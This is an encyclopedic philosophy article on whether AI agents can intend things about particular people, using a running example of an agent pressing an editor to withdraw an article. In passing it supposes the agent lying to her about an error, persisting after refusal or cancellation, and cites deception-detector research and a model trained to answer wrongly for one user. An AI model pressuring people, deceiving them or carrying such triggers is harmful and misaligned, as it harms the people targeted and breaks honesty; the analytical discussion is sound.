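# Whether AI agents have intentions directed at particular people or objects

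## What it means to intend something about one particular person or thing

Whether an AI agent can have an intention directed at a particular person or object is a question in the philosophy of mind that has recently become practical. An AI agent is a computer system, today usually a language model running in a loop, that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. It can write to a woman by name, write again when she does not answer, and press her to do something she would rather not do. It is natural to say that the agent is "after her", which assumes both that it has intentions and that at least one of them is about her in particular. The agent might instead have intentions only about whoever holds her job or stands in the way of the task.

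### How an agent meets people

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition on which it has seen the field converging. A person gives the agent a task. The model receives all the text available to it at that moment, called its context window, which contains instructions, descriptions of the tools, and a record of what has happened so far. It produces more text, part of which may be a tool call, such as a request to send a certain message to a certain address. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model takes another turn. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the agent checks its progress against these results, may stop to ask a human for guidance, and usually finishes when the task is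 complete or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.

The person who sets an agent's task need not name anyone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents. It includes only systems that can break a high-level objective into steps, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things in their environment, and cope with under-specified instructions. Such an agent can start from a goal and work out for itself whom to write to.

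An agent first encounters a person as text, such as a name on a web page, an email address, an account handle or a line in a file. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and access to Discord chat, and twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to them and trying to make them fail. OpenClaw, the open-source framework behind these agents, put a file about the user into the context window on every turn. It also kept a long-term memory file and daily logs, and the agents could edit all of these files. *ClawGUI* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that extracts contact names and relationships from its work and stores them. It later retrieves the entries closest in meaning to the current task, so that it can recognise someone who has come up before. None of this guarantees that the text belongs to the right person, because anyone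 can put a name on an account. Shapira and colleagues caution against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority.

### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers distinguish intentionality from intention. Intentionality is the power of a mental state to be about something or to stand for it. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, fears, love and hatred all have intentionality. An intention is another such state, with a special role in bringing about action. Someone who intends to do something is committed to doing it, and that commitment guides their behaviour until they do it or give it up.

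A reader might believe that Ana Ruiz edits a newsletter and hope that she will resign. Both the belief and the hope are about Ana, but neither commits the reader to doing anything. If the reader intends to talk her into resigning, that intention is also about Ana, but it settles what the reader is going to do. What a machine would need to have an intention like this depends on one's theory of intention.

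Some work on language models also distinguishes between words being about something and an agent intending something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Grindrod that a model's words can have intentionality, because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and states of affairs outside it. The paper replies that this would leave open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally, and so would give no reason to credit it with a mind. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues instead that the outputs mean nothing, because models lack the intentions that meaning requires. Grindrod's view at least allows that an agent that intends nothing could write an email about Ana, much as a printed address label is about her.

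### De re and de dicto

An attitude is *de re* ("about the thing") if it concerns one particular individual, whatever description that individual fits. It is *de dicto* ("about what is said") if it concerns whoever or whatever fits a description. Michael Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, starts from a sentence that the philosopher W. V. Quine examined in 1956: "Ralph believes that someone is a spy." It may mean only that Ralph believes there are spies, as most people do. Or it may mean that there is some person whom Ralph believes to be a spy, in which case, as Quine observed, the FBI would take an interest in Ralph. Logicians mark the difference by the position of the quantifier ∃x, "there is an x such that":

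- de dicto: Ralph believes: ∃x (x is a spy)
- de re: ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, regards Quine's contrast between "notional" and "relational" senses of verbs like "believe" as intuitive and sound, though he finds that philosophers often confuse it with another of Quine's distinctions. Nelson separates three versions of the contrast. The first is grammatical and depends on whether a pronoun inside the report of the belief refers back to a name or quantifier outside it. The second depends on whether the report stays true when a different name or description of the same person is substituted. On the third, which Nelson calls metaphysical, a report is de re if it directly attributes a property to the person, such as the property that Ralph believes him to be a spy. This third version matters most for AI agents, because the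 question is about the agent and its target rather than the English sentences used to describe them.

In Nelson's example, Sally has reason to think, on purely general grounds, that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill, so Sally's belief fits him, but he plays no part in her thinking. Brenda has watched from her hotel room as Bill enjoys himself, and her belief is about him. Some philosophers accept that Sally also has a de re belief about Bill, because they think having any description that fits him is enough. David Kaplan argued against this view in 1969 with the case of the shortest spy. Ralph can reason that there are finitely many spies, that no two have exactly the same height, and that the shortest spy is therefore a spy, but this doesn't give him anyone to report to the FBI.

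Kaplan seems to be right about that, and his case matters for agents because they begin many tasks with only a description. But his case doesn't show that an agent must see or meet someone to have an attitude about that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is about Jospin even if she has never seen him. So knowing people only through text doesn't by itself settle whether agents can have attitudes about them. Theories of reference address what is needed beyond a description.

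The same two readings exist for intentions. Suppose that an agent's task is to have an editor withdraw an article:

- de dicto: the agent intends: ∃x (x is the editor and x withdraws the article)
- de re: ∃x (the agent intends that x withdraw the article)

### The editor who left

Someone tells an agent to get the editor of a newsletter to withdraw an article. The agent learns from the newsletter's staff page that the editor is Ana Ruiz, saves her name and address in a memory file, and writes to her. She refuses, and it writes again. Then the newsletter announces that Ben Cole has replaced her.

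If the agent turns to Ben, the new editor, its effort was directed at whoever was editor. If it keeps pursuing Ana, who no longer has any say over the article, there is some reason to think its effort was directed at her in particular. But the agent may not have read the announcement, or it may have calculated that Ana can still influence Ben.

The agent's notes may also be incomplete. When a context window nears its limit, many agents replace the record with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns that too aggressive a summary can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. To limit such losses, OpenClaw first prompts the model to save lasting information to a dated note, as *A Life of Its Own* (2026) documents. Suppose the original instruction shrinks to "get Ana Ruiz to withdraw the article". The agent will then keep contacting Ana after she leaves. Had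 the summary kept "the editor" and lost the name, the agent would have looked up the staff page again and found Ben. Since the difference depends only on which phrase was dropped, it would be odd to conclude that the agent is fixated on Ana. A change of editor is therefore informative only if the agent knows about it, still has its original instruction, and has nothing to gain from Ana.

An agent that switches to Ben when he takes over as editor may still have had an intention about Ana in particular. Suppose a human assistant with the same job intends to telephone Ana on Tuesday. That intention is about Ana, but it serves a larger aim in which she figures only as the editor. When Ben takes over, the assistant drops the call and keeps the aim. The agent could likewise have had a de re intention about Ana as one step in a de dicto plan. Its switch to Ben shows what the plan as a whole was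 for, but not what the agent intended about Ana along the way.

### Four claims about an agent and its target

People who say that an agent "targeted" Ana may have any of four things in mind, each of which credits the agent with more than the one before:

1. The agent's behaviour affects Ana.
2. The behaviour tracks Ana, adjusting so that it stays on her as she moves or changes.
3. The agent represents Ana: it has an internal state that stands for her and can be correct or mistaken about her.
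4. The agent has an intention whose content includes Ana.

An agent's behaviour can affect someone without tracking her. Suppose an agent sends all its messages to a shared mailbox for "the editor". Ana reads them and they upset her. On Monday Ben takes over the mailbox and the messages reach him instead, although the agent hasn't changed what it does. The messages affected Ana only while she was the one reading the mailbox.

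An agent can track a person without representing her. Suppose it follows a simple rule, which is to reply to the newest message in the thread. Ana leaves the newsletter and sends an angry answer from her private address, then another a month later from her new job. The agent's replies reach her at each new address. It doesn't have to connect the three addresses with one woman, because Ana links each new address to the thread by writing from it. The latest address represents at most a place to send the next reply, so it isn't even a small representation of Ana. If Ben answered in the thread, the agent would reply to him in the same way.

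An agent can also represent Ana without intending anything about her. Suppose its memory file reads "Ana Ruiz, editor until May, refused twice, now works in radio", and the model uses this when it tells Ben that his predecessor turned the request down. The agent represents Ana because it uses the entry as information about her, which can be wrong (she may have gone into television). The entry alone would not be enough, since a card index could hold the same sentence. But Ben is the only person the agent is trying to influence.

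If Ben withdrew the article, the task would be complete. If the agent still kept pressing Ana for an apology, even through changes of address and job, its behaviour would be a good candidate for an intention with Ana in its content. Whether it actually showed such an intention would depend on what counts as an intention, and on whether a leftover instruction explained the behaviour equally well.

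The list ranks the claims by how much they attribute to the agent, but a higher claim can be true even when a lower one is false. For example, an agent might intend to persuade Ana but send every message to a misspelt address, so that she never learns of the attempt.

Researchers who study agents often deliberately limit their claims to behaviour. When Shapira and colleagues write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something, they mean its observable behaviour and its reports about itself, and they make no claims about inner representation. Staufer and colleagues use "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand, without attributing human-like intentionality or consciousness. This policy is sensible for a security test or a catalogue of products, but it leaves open whether agents have inner representations or intentions.

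### When there is no such person

Suppose "Ana Ruiz" is a pen name that the newsletter's staff share, and no such woman exists. The agent saves notes about her, drafts appeals to her sense of fairness and plans what to do if she refuses. It is hard to say what these notes, appeals and plans are directed at.

The puzzle comes from Franz Brentano, whose work launched the modern discussion of intentionality. In 1874 he wrote that every mental phenomenon includes something as its object, and he used a medieval phrase, "intentional inexistence", to describe how. Readers still dispute whether he meant that the object exists in the mind, that it need not exist at all, or both. Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, complains that analytical philosophers in particular have misread him. In an appendix added in 1911, Brentano pointed out that if one thing is larger than another,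 or causes another, both exist, but if someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. He suggested that thinking of a thing might therefore be merely "quasi-relational". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists, whereas a person can love Anna Karenina, a character in a novel.

If Ana does not exist, the agent cannot affect or track her, so the two claims about behaviour are false. The other two are less clear. On the orthodox account that the encyclopedia describes, a singular thought, meaning a thought about one individual that does not pick it out only by a description, is possible only if that individual exists. The agent's plan would then be something else, perhaps a de dicto plan about whoever bears the name, rather than a de re intention that failed. Yet the memory file, the drafts and the activity inside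 the model could be exactly the same as if Ana were real. If the orthodox account is right, inspecting the agent alone could never establish that one of its intentions is about a particular person. One would also have to check that the person exists and that the agent's information comes from her in the right way.

### Leaving consciousness open

None of the four claims is about experience. The claims about affecting and tracking concern behaviour, the claim about representation concerns what an internal state stands for and whether it can be wrong, and the claim about intention concerns commitment and what guides action. All four can be investigated without taking a view on whether agents feel anything.

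Some philosophers hold that intentionality depends on consciousness, and Brentano thought that only mental phenomena have it. Anyone who takes the first view and is sure that agents are not conscious will deny that agents represent things or have intentions. But they can still ask whether an agent's intentions, if it had any, would be about Ana or only about whoever is the editor. What the agent does when Ben takes over her job bears on that question, whether or not the agent is conscious.

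## What it takes for a machine to intend anything

Suppose the agent trying to get Ana Ruiz to withdraw an article writes to her on Monday and saves a note in its memory file: "If Ana has not answered by Thursday, write again." On Thursday it reads the note, finds no answer and writes again. If a human assistant did this, anyone would say he had intended since Monday to write again if she stayed silent. Whether the same is true of the agent depends on what an intention is.

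Philosophers have given three main answers. Interpretationists ask whether ascribing intentions to a system explains its behaviour well. Planning theorists look for a state that settles what the system will do and organises its further plans. Representationalists look for an internal state that represents what the system is to do and causes it to do it. Two people could agree about every message an agent sent and still disagree about whether it intended to send them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider disputes about these systems to similar disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

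### Explaining behaviour from the outside

Daniel Dennett set out his version of interpretationism in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess computer as his main example. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, or from its program. Neither method is practical against a good program, but the opponent can instead assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will pick the best move it can find. Dennett called this the intentional stance and argued that a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy works on it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes a later formulation, which requires only that the system be "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way.

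The agent seems to pass this test. If we assume it believes Ana hasn't answered, wants the article withdrawn and intends to write on Thursday, we can predict that it will send a second message that day, probably mentioning the first, unless Ana agrees on Wednesday. In practice, nobody could make these predictions from the numbers inside the model.

Donald Davidson reached a related view by thinking about language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't find out what her words mean without knowing what she believes, or vice versa, so he has to start by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings. Davidson's requirements for having thoughts were stricter than Dennett's. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he argued that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others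 has thoughts, because having a belief requires some grasp of the difference between being right and being mistaken. That excludes the chess computer, but it is much less clear that it excludes an agent that can tell Ana she has misread its last email.

The standard objection to Dennett is that his view gives even thermostats beliefs and desires. A thermostat switches on the boiler because it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is at 18. This didn't trouble Dennett much. In *True Believers* (1981) he pointed out that the same device could regulate the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently, so very little ties its inner state to temperature. With more sensors and more ways of acting, fewer interpretations of its inner states would fit. He thought there was no particular moment when such a system starts to have real beliefs. He also held that the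 intentional stance has to be useful for prediction. It isn't for a thermostat, because anyone who knows that the device is a switch attached to a temperature sensor can already predict everything it does.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) gives a similar answer about the chess computer. The computer's "beliefs" can be used only for one game, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost everything that people write about, can combine to yield new conclusions, and in agents guide action in the world. This comparison seems right, but it doesn't show that every ascription to an agent is justified. The Thursday message has another, more mundane explanation, that the agent does what its notes tell it to do. Both explanations predict the message, but their predictions differ if the user mentions on Wednesday, while discussing something else, that Ana has agreed by telephone.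 An agent that only follows its notes will write to her anyway.

List suggests modifying Dennett's view by treating success in explaining a system through beliefs and goals as evidence that it has them, rather than as what having them consists in. He compares this success to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. If List is right, an agent could be highly predictable from the intentional stance and still lack intentions, just as some people with licences can't drive.

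### Commitment and plans

Beliefs and desires don't obviously add up to an intention. A person can want both to eat a cake and to lose weight, but can't sensibly intend both to eat the cake and to leave it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are distinctive because they settle what to do. Suppose an assistant has decided to telephone Ana on Thursday at ten. His intention gives him a further problem to solve, which is finding her number. It also rules out other options, so he turns down a meeting at ten. He doesn't reconsider the decision every hour, although he would if he learned that Ana was in hospital. When Thursday comes, the intention controls what he does.

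Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put much of this into a formal logic for artificial agents in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They first defined a persistent goal. An agent x has p as a persistent goal if three conditions hold:

- x believes that p is not true now: BEL(x, ¬p).
- x has chosen that p will be true later: GOAL(x, LATER p).
- x will keep that goal at least until it believes that p has come true, or that p never will: BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, □¬p).

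For Cohen and Levesque, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done it and of having believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If the agent means to write to Ana on Thursday but a fault in the mail program sends the draft on Tuesday, it has not carried out its intention. Cohen and Levesque saw that an agent meeting only these conditions would be fanatical, so they also defined a goal that depends on a reason. The agent may drop this goal when it no longer believes the reason holds, for example that the user still wants the article withdrawn.

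The first condition is easy for the agent to meet, at least in its behaviour, because it checks the inbox before it writes. The second is harder, because for Cohen and Levesque an agent's chosen goals have to be consistent with each other and with its beliefs. A language model's apparent goals come from the text it learned from, its later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. An agent might be told both to get the withdrawal and never to pester anyone who has refused. If it follows whichever instruction it read most recently, it has not really chosen between them.

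The condition about keeping the goal causes the most trouble. If compaction removes the goal from the agent's context window, the agent stops trying to get Ana's agreement, although it hasn't come to believe that she has agreed, that she never will, or that the user has lost interest. Taken literally, the definition implies that the agent never had the persistent goal, and also that a man who intends to buy milk and forgets never intended to buy it, which is plainly false. A more reasonable version of the condition requires that, while its memory is working, the agent give up goals because of what it has learned and not because something else has filled its context window.

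The belief just before the action is also hard to check. An agent often writes "I will now email Ana" and then emails her. That sentence might express a state that produces the email, or the model might produce both the sentence and the email in response to the same earlier text. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the model's internal computation.

### Looking for the state itself

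In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein first ask whether language models represent anything. They focus on a model's activations, the temporary patterns of numbers inside the network as it processes a text, rather than the text it produces. They take five conditions from existing theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

The informational condition is that an internal state carries information about the world, roughly as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, to identify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the model used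 the information, since the probes might have computed the board from a record of the moves. So the researchers edited the activations as if a square had changed, and the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. This meets the causal condition, which Goldstein and Levinstein take from Jerry Fodor.

Fodor also required that representations work together roughly as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein point to models that learn general methods and apply them to new cases. The structural condition is that relations among internal states mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. After seeing examples involving only north and east on a small grid, GPT-3 could answer questions about south and west. Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents what natural selection, or some similar process, gave it the function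 of representing. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is similar enough to selection because it keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors, although it changes them in a chosen direction rather than at random.

The evidence is strongest for carrying and using information. The case for reasoning is weaker, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves report findings against it. Some researchers think Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules, and other models have learned incoherent maps. Even meeting all five conditions would show only that a model represents things, not that it intends anything.

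Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether models also have stable dispositions to act, and leave the question open. They are impressed by software-writing agents, which divide an objective into steps, often write out a plan and then follow it, and try again when something fails. But they also note that users set the agents' goals, that training may have produced a patchwork of habits rather than a unified set of goals, and that each session begins with no memory of earlier ones. The last point doesn't hold for an agent with a memory file, such as the one that kept the note about Thursday.

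The philosopher Iwan Williams asks the narrower question directly in "Intention-like representations in language models?", and he explained the paper, then still under review, in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. He looks for internal states with five features that human intentions typically have:

- Directive function: the state's job is to change the world and not to describe it.
- Distality: the state can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
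- Abstraction: it can leave details open, as an intention to find a well-paid job does.
- Commitment: it settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it prompts the choice of means and constrains other intentions.

Williams is careful not to present these as a definition, and he draws heavily on Bratman for the last two. He applies them to two findings by other researchers. In the first, a model is given pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", then the word "up", and answers "down". Researchers found a pattern of activity, called a function vector, that encodes the task of giving a word's opposite. When they inserted it while the model was processing the word "common" on its own, the model answered "rare". In the second, Anthropic gave its model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active in Claude before it had written any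 of the next line. That feature influenced the final rhyme and the words leading up to it.

He finds some evidence of directive function, although he doubts whether a state that arose only because it helped to predict text has the function of directing anything. The states vary in how abstract they are and how far ahead they reach, and the evidence of planning is fairly strong. The evidence of commitment is weakest. While "rabbit" was active, so were "habit" and a second "grab it", and each pushed the output in a different direction. The model ends with a set of probabilities, and a random draw picks the word. This looks more like leaning towards several options than choosing one.

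Williams's cases involve a model completing a pair of words or a couplet, but an agent running in a loop does more. Once it has sampled the words "write again" and saved them, the alternatives are gone, and every later turn starts from the note. The commitment may then be in the file, as a busy person's commitments are partly in her diary, but only if the agent treats the note as settling the question. If any stray remark in the next email would make it drop the plan, saving the note did not commit the agent to anything.

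A mixed verdict can still answer the question of whether a machine intends anything. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs. Human beliefs already vary in this way. People with Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they don't revise their other beliefs to fit. One could treat intention similarly and say that an agent's state is strong on planning and weak on commitment. That seems better than forcing a yes or no, provided the scores aren't then combined into a single measure of intention.

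### Is it only playing a part?

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. One can say that the character wants or intends something, as with a character in a play, without supposing that the model does. In their example of a guessing game, the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object and the user asks questions about it. A human player would have one object in mind from the start, but if the user asks the chatbot to reveal its object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything said before.

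The usual reply to the view that AI models only role-play having intentions is that a part needs someone to play it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that an improvising actor's character sounds angry because the actor does intend to make it sound angry. A defender of role play might compare the model instead to a parlour game in which several people each add a few words to a story, which ends up making sense although nobody intended it. That comparison suits older models that drifted from one voice to another, but it is harder to apply to current assistants, which keep a stable persona, take in new information and cooperate with other systems.

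An actor who plays a stalker intends to portray one, not to stalk anybody. By analogy, the agent might intend only to produce what a persistent negotiator would write, and that intention wouldn't be about Ana. But if an actor telephones a real woman every night in character, knowing that she is real and that she hears him, he is harassing her. So the role-play view is weakest where an agent treats its emails as having real effects, for instance by checking whether they arrived and what the recipient did next. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it unclear whether a model told to act as a deceiver has any deceptive intent.

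### Is its meaning borrowed?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his view, the symbols, like words on a page, have meaning only for the people who wrote the rules and read the answers. If he is right, the agent intends nothing, and "Ana" in its memory file refers to Ana only because people use the name for her.

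Critics of Searle's Chinese room replied that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Goldstein and Levinstein don't discuss Searle's room, but they answer a related worry, that a system which receives only text has no connection with the things the text is about. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model, so a long causal chain connects the model to cats. A representation also doesn't have to be caused by the thing it represents. A barometer represents a coming storm, though the storm doesn't cause the reading or result from it. Dennett went further in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) and argued that human minds also borrow their meaning, from natural selection.

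None of this would have persuaded Searle, who could accept the causal chains and say that they only bring in more symbols. Anyone who shares his intuition about the Chinese room has a general reason to deny that agents have intentions, and more experiments with agents will not remove that reason. On the other side, Lederman and Mahowald point out that models can coin new names, whose reference is hard to explain as borrowed because nobody has used them before.

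Another worry, which seems less serious, is that the agent's goals come from a user. Employees get most of their goals from other people, and an assistant whose boss told him to write to Ana still intends to write to her.

### Does it change with the wording?

Small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If an agent presses Ana when the user writes "Get her to withdraw it" but leaves her alone when the user writes "Please have her withdraw it", it is hard to say the agent has a goal that explains both responses.

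They sketch two replies. One is that each session creates a separate agent with its own goals, so the agent playing chess wants to win, while the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. The other is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. List adds a more modest point from Levinstein and Herrmann, that even a system trained only to predict text may develop internal states that function as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction.

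The second reply needs care because "It wants to please the user" will fit almost any output unless we say in advance what would please the user and then find a case in which the agent could do something else. The first reply is more promising for intentions, since a plan about Ana has to stay stable only while the agent is working on her case. But it doesn't help if the instability occurs within one session.

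### Can one tell a belief from a goal?

Suppose the agent tells Ana that her article contains a serious error when it doesn't. The agent may know this and be lying to get her to withdraw the article. Or something in its instructions may have convinced it that there is an error, in which case it is being honest. Its message fits either explanation. In general, different goals can explain the same behaviour if we also assume different beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no fact that determines whether those claims are true.

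A dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden, may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned a habit. The same distinction applies to a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. An observer could easily think the model was hostile to Alice. More likely, her name triggers the wrong answers, and the model isn't trying to get her to believe anything.

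Their remedy is to change the prompt so that only the belief or only the goal should differ, and then see how the model's actions change. Smith and colleagues think this helps but is hard to do well, because a new prompt may alter more than the researcher meant it to. The same problem arises with people, but it rarely leads anyone to conclude that people have no intentions. Observers share a lot of background knowledge about what people normally want, and they have much less of it for agents.

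### Who would have the intention?

If there is an intention to write to Ana on Thursday, something must have it. David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) raises a similar question about what the partner in a conversation is. For an agent, the main candidates for what has the intention are the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced), a single session, and the persona the model presents.

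The weights are a poor candidate. The same weights may be running thousands of sessions at once, and in one of them another user's agent may be helping Ana defend her article. If the weights had the intentions of every session, they would intend both that she withdraw the article and that she keep it. The weights also don't change when an agent takes on a task or finishes one. They can store general dispositions, such as a tendency to try again after a refusal, but nothing about Thursday.

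A persona, such as a polite and persistent assistant, may explain the tone of the emails, but it has the same difficulty because it appears in many sessions that contain no information about Ana. A single session is a much better candidate for having the intention, because it contains the task, the name and the plan. But suppose the session that wrote the note ended on Monday, and a new one reads the note on Thursday. If each session is a separate agent, then Monday's agent left instructions for a successor, as a nurse does at the end of a shift, and neither agent held an intention for three days and then carried it out.

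List says that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. This suggests that the whole system is another candidate for having intentions. For an agent with a memory, the system would include the files and tools as well as the model. It exists from Monday to Thursday, so it seems to be the best candidate for long-term intentions. If the user switches to a different company's model on Wednesday and keeps the files, the intention may survive the change. That is odd, but less so if one thinks of a firm, which can stick to a plan while it replaces its staff.

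### What would count as evidence

For an interpretationist, the evidence of intention is a record of successful predictions across varied situations, where simpler explanations fail. The telephone call on Wednesday is a small test of this kind. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a more systematic one, in which an agent had to reach a goal on a grid. Its performance held up when the researchers transformed the grid without making the task harder, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal and hadn't just learned a route. According to the paper, there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

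A planning theorist would want to test the agent by interrupting it. If Ana's address stops working, the agent should look for another way to reach her. If the user proposes something that would make the Thursday message pointless, it should notice the conflict. It should also ignore irrelevant distractions and drop the plan when the user cancels the task. If the agent was writing to Ana because the user wanted it to, persisting after the cancellation counts against its having the intention, at least on the version of Cohen and Levesque's account that ties a goal to a reason.

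A representationalist needs to find a state that exists before the action and then change it. List gives two conditions for a state to make the difference to an action: the agent would not have acted without the state, and would have acted with it in similar circumstances. Experiments on rhyme come close to meeting these conditions for a single word. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) altered models' activity at the end of one line, which changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual next step, which is to call a state an intention if it plays the role that intentions play in common-sense psychology. The paper argues that the tools for doing this have problems even in standard cases.

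Researchers who examined only the network on Tuesday would not find the plan to send the Thursday message, because at that point the plan exists only as a line in a file. They would have to edit the file, changing "Thursday" to "Friday" or "Ana" to "Ben", and then see whether the agent follows the new line regardless or detects that it no longer fits the task.

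## What makes a word or a thought about one individual

Many women share the name Ana Ruiz, and the agent has met none of them. If its note "write to Ana Ruiz again" is about the editor of the newsletter rather than a dentist in Seville, something must connect the note to the editor. Philosophers have proposed four main kinds of connection: a description that fits her, a causal chain that leads back to her, an ability to tell her from other people, and a mental file that collects information from her. They developed these theories for humans and have more recently begun to ask whether the theories also apply to language models.

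### Four theories

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, at least as many later philosophers read them, thought a name refers through a description. Suppose the agent associates "Ana Ruiz" with "the editor of the newsletter". The name in its notes then refers to whoever is the only editor, which is Ana. But if the name depends on that description alone, it will start referring to Ben the day he replaces her, which is absurd. John Searle's version, in *Proper Names* (1958), handles this case better. He thought a name goes with a loose bundle of descriptions and refers to whoever fits enough of them, so one outdated description doesn't change whom the name refers to.

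Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a speaker can use a name to refer to someone even if everything the speaker believes about that person is wrong. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had found the proof and that Gödel had stolen it. If names worked by description, people who say "Gödel proved incompleteness" would be talking about Schmidt, but they seem to be saying something false about Gödel. On Kripke's account, parents name a baby and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. A later speaker refers to that person because the chain leads back to him. Keith Donnellan reached a similar view in 1970 by asking what historically explains a speaker's use of a name. So suppose the newsletter's staff page lists Ana as its founder, when Carla founded it. An agent that repeats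 this in an email has written something false about Ana, not something true about Carla.

Kripke's account requires very little of the person at the end of the chain. Russell had set a much stricter requirement for thinking about a particular thing, which was that the thinker be acquainted with it. He came to hold that people are acquainted with their own experiences but not with one another. By that standard even Ana's husband has no thought about her in particular, so the standard is little use for judging agents. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans kept a weaker requirement, that a thinker must know which thing he is thinking about. He can meet it by perceiving the thing, being able to recognise it, or knowing something true of it alone. Suppose a man once saw two indistinguishable steel balls, and now remembers nothing about one that he doesn't also remember about the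 other. By Evans's requirement, he can't think about just one of them, although each ball separately contributed to his memory.

François Recanati's *Mental Files* (2012) combines a causal link with the way people organise what they know. Someone opens a mental file on a person when she has a way of getting information about him, such as seeing him or hearing others talk about him. The file is about the person she is related to in this way, even if much of what it contains is false. Suppose a man met Ana at a party and has exchanged emails with "the editor", without realising that Ana is the editor. He has two files on her, so he can think the woman at the party was charming and the editor is rude. When he finds out, he merges the files.

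### Will any description do?

Suppose the agent has read its instruction to get the editor to withdraw the article, but hasn't yet looked up who the editor is. Latitudinarians hold that any description that fits exactly one individual is enough for a de re attitude, so they would say that the agent already has an intention about Ana, if it has intentions at all.

People often talk as if a description were enough to make a thought about a particular individual. In an example from Ernest Sosa (1970), a lieutenant orders the shortest man to go first, and the sergeant tells that man, "The lieutenant wants you to go first." The sergeant seems to be telling the truth, even if the lieutenant has no idea who is shortest. It is also hard to say where else to draw the line. Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, before any astronomer had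 identified Neptune through a telescope. It is natural to say that he had beliefs about Neptune. If a description was enough for him, a latitudinarian will ask why it isn't enough for the agent.

But Le Verrier had more than a description of Neptune, because the planet's pull on Uranus produced the evidence he reasoned from. Ralph has no such connection to Kaplan's shortest spy, whom he can describe without any evidence about that spy in particular. Opponents also object that if these attitudes are as easy to have as the latitudinarian view implies, they can't explain anything. The agent can't write to Ana until it finds out who the editor is. If it had an intention about her all along, it is hard to say what changed when it read the staff page.

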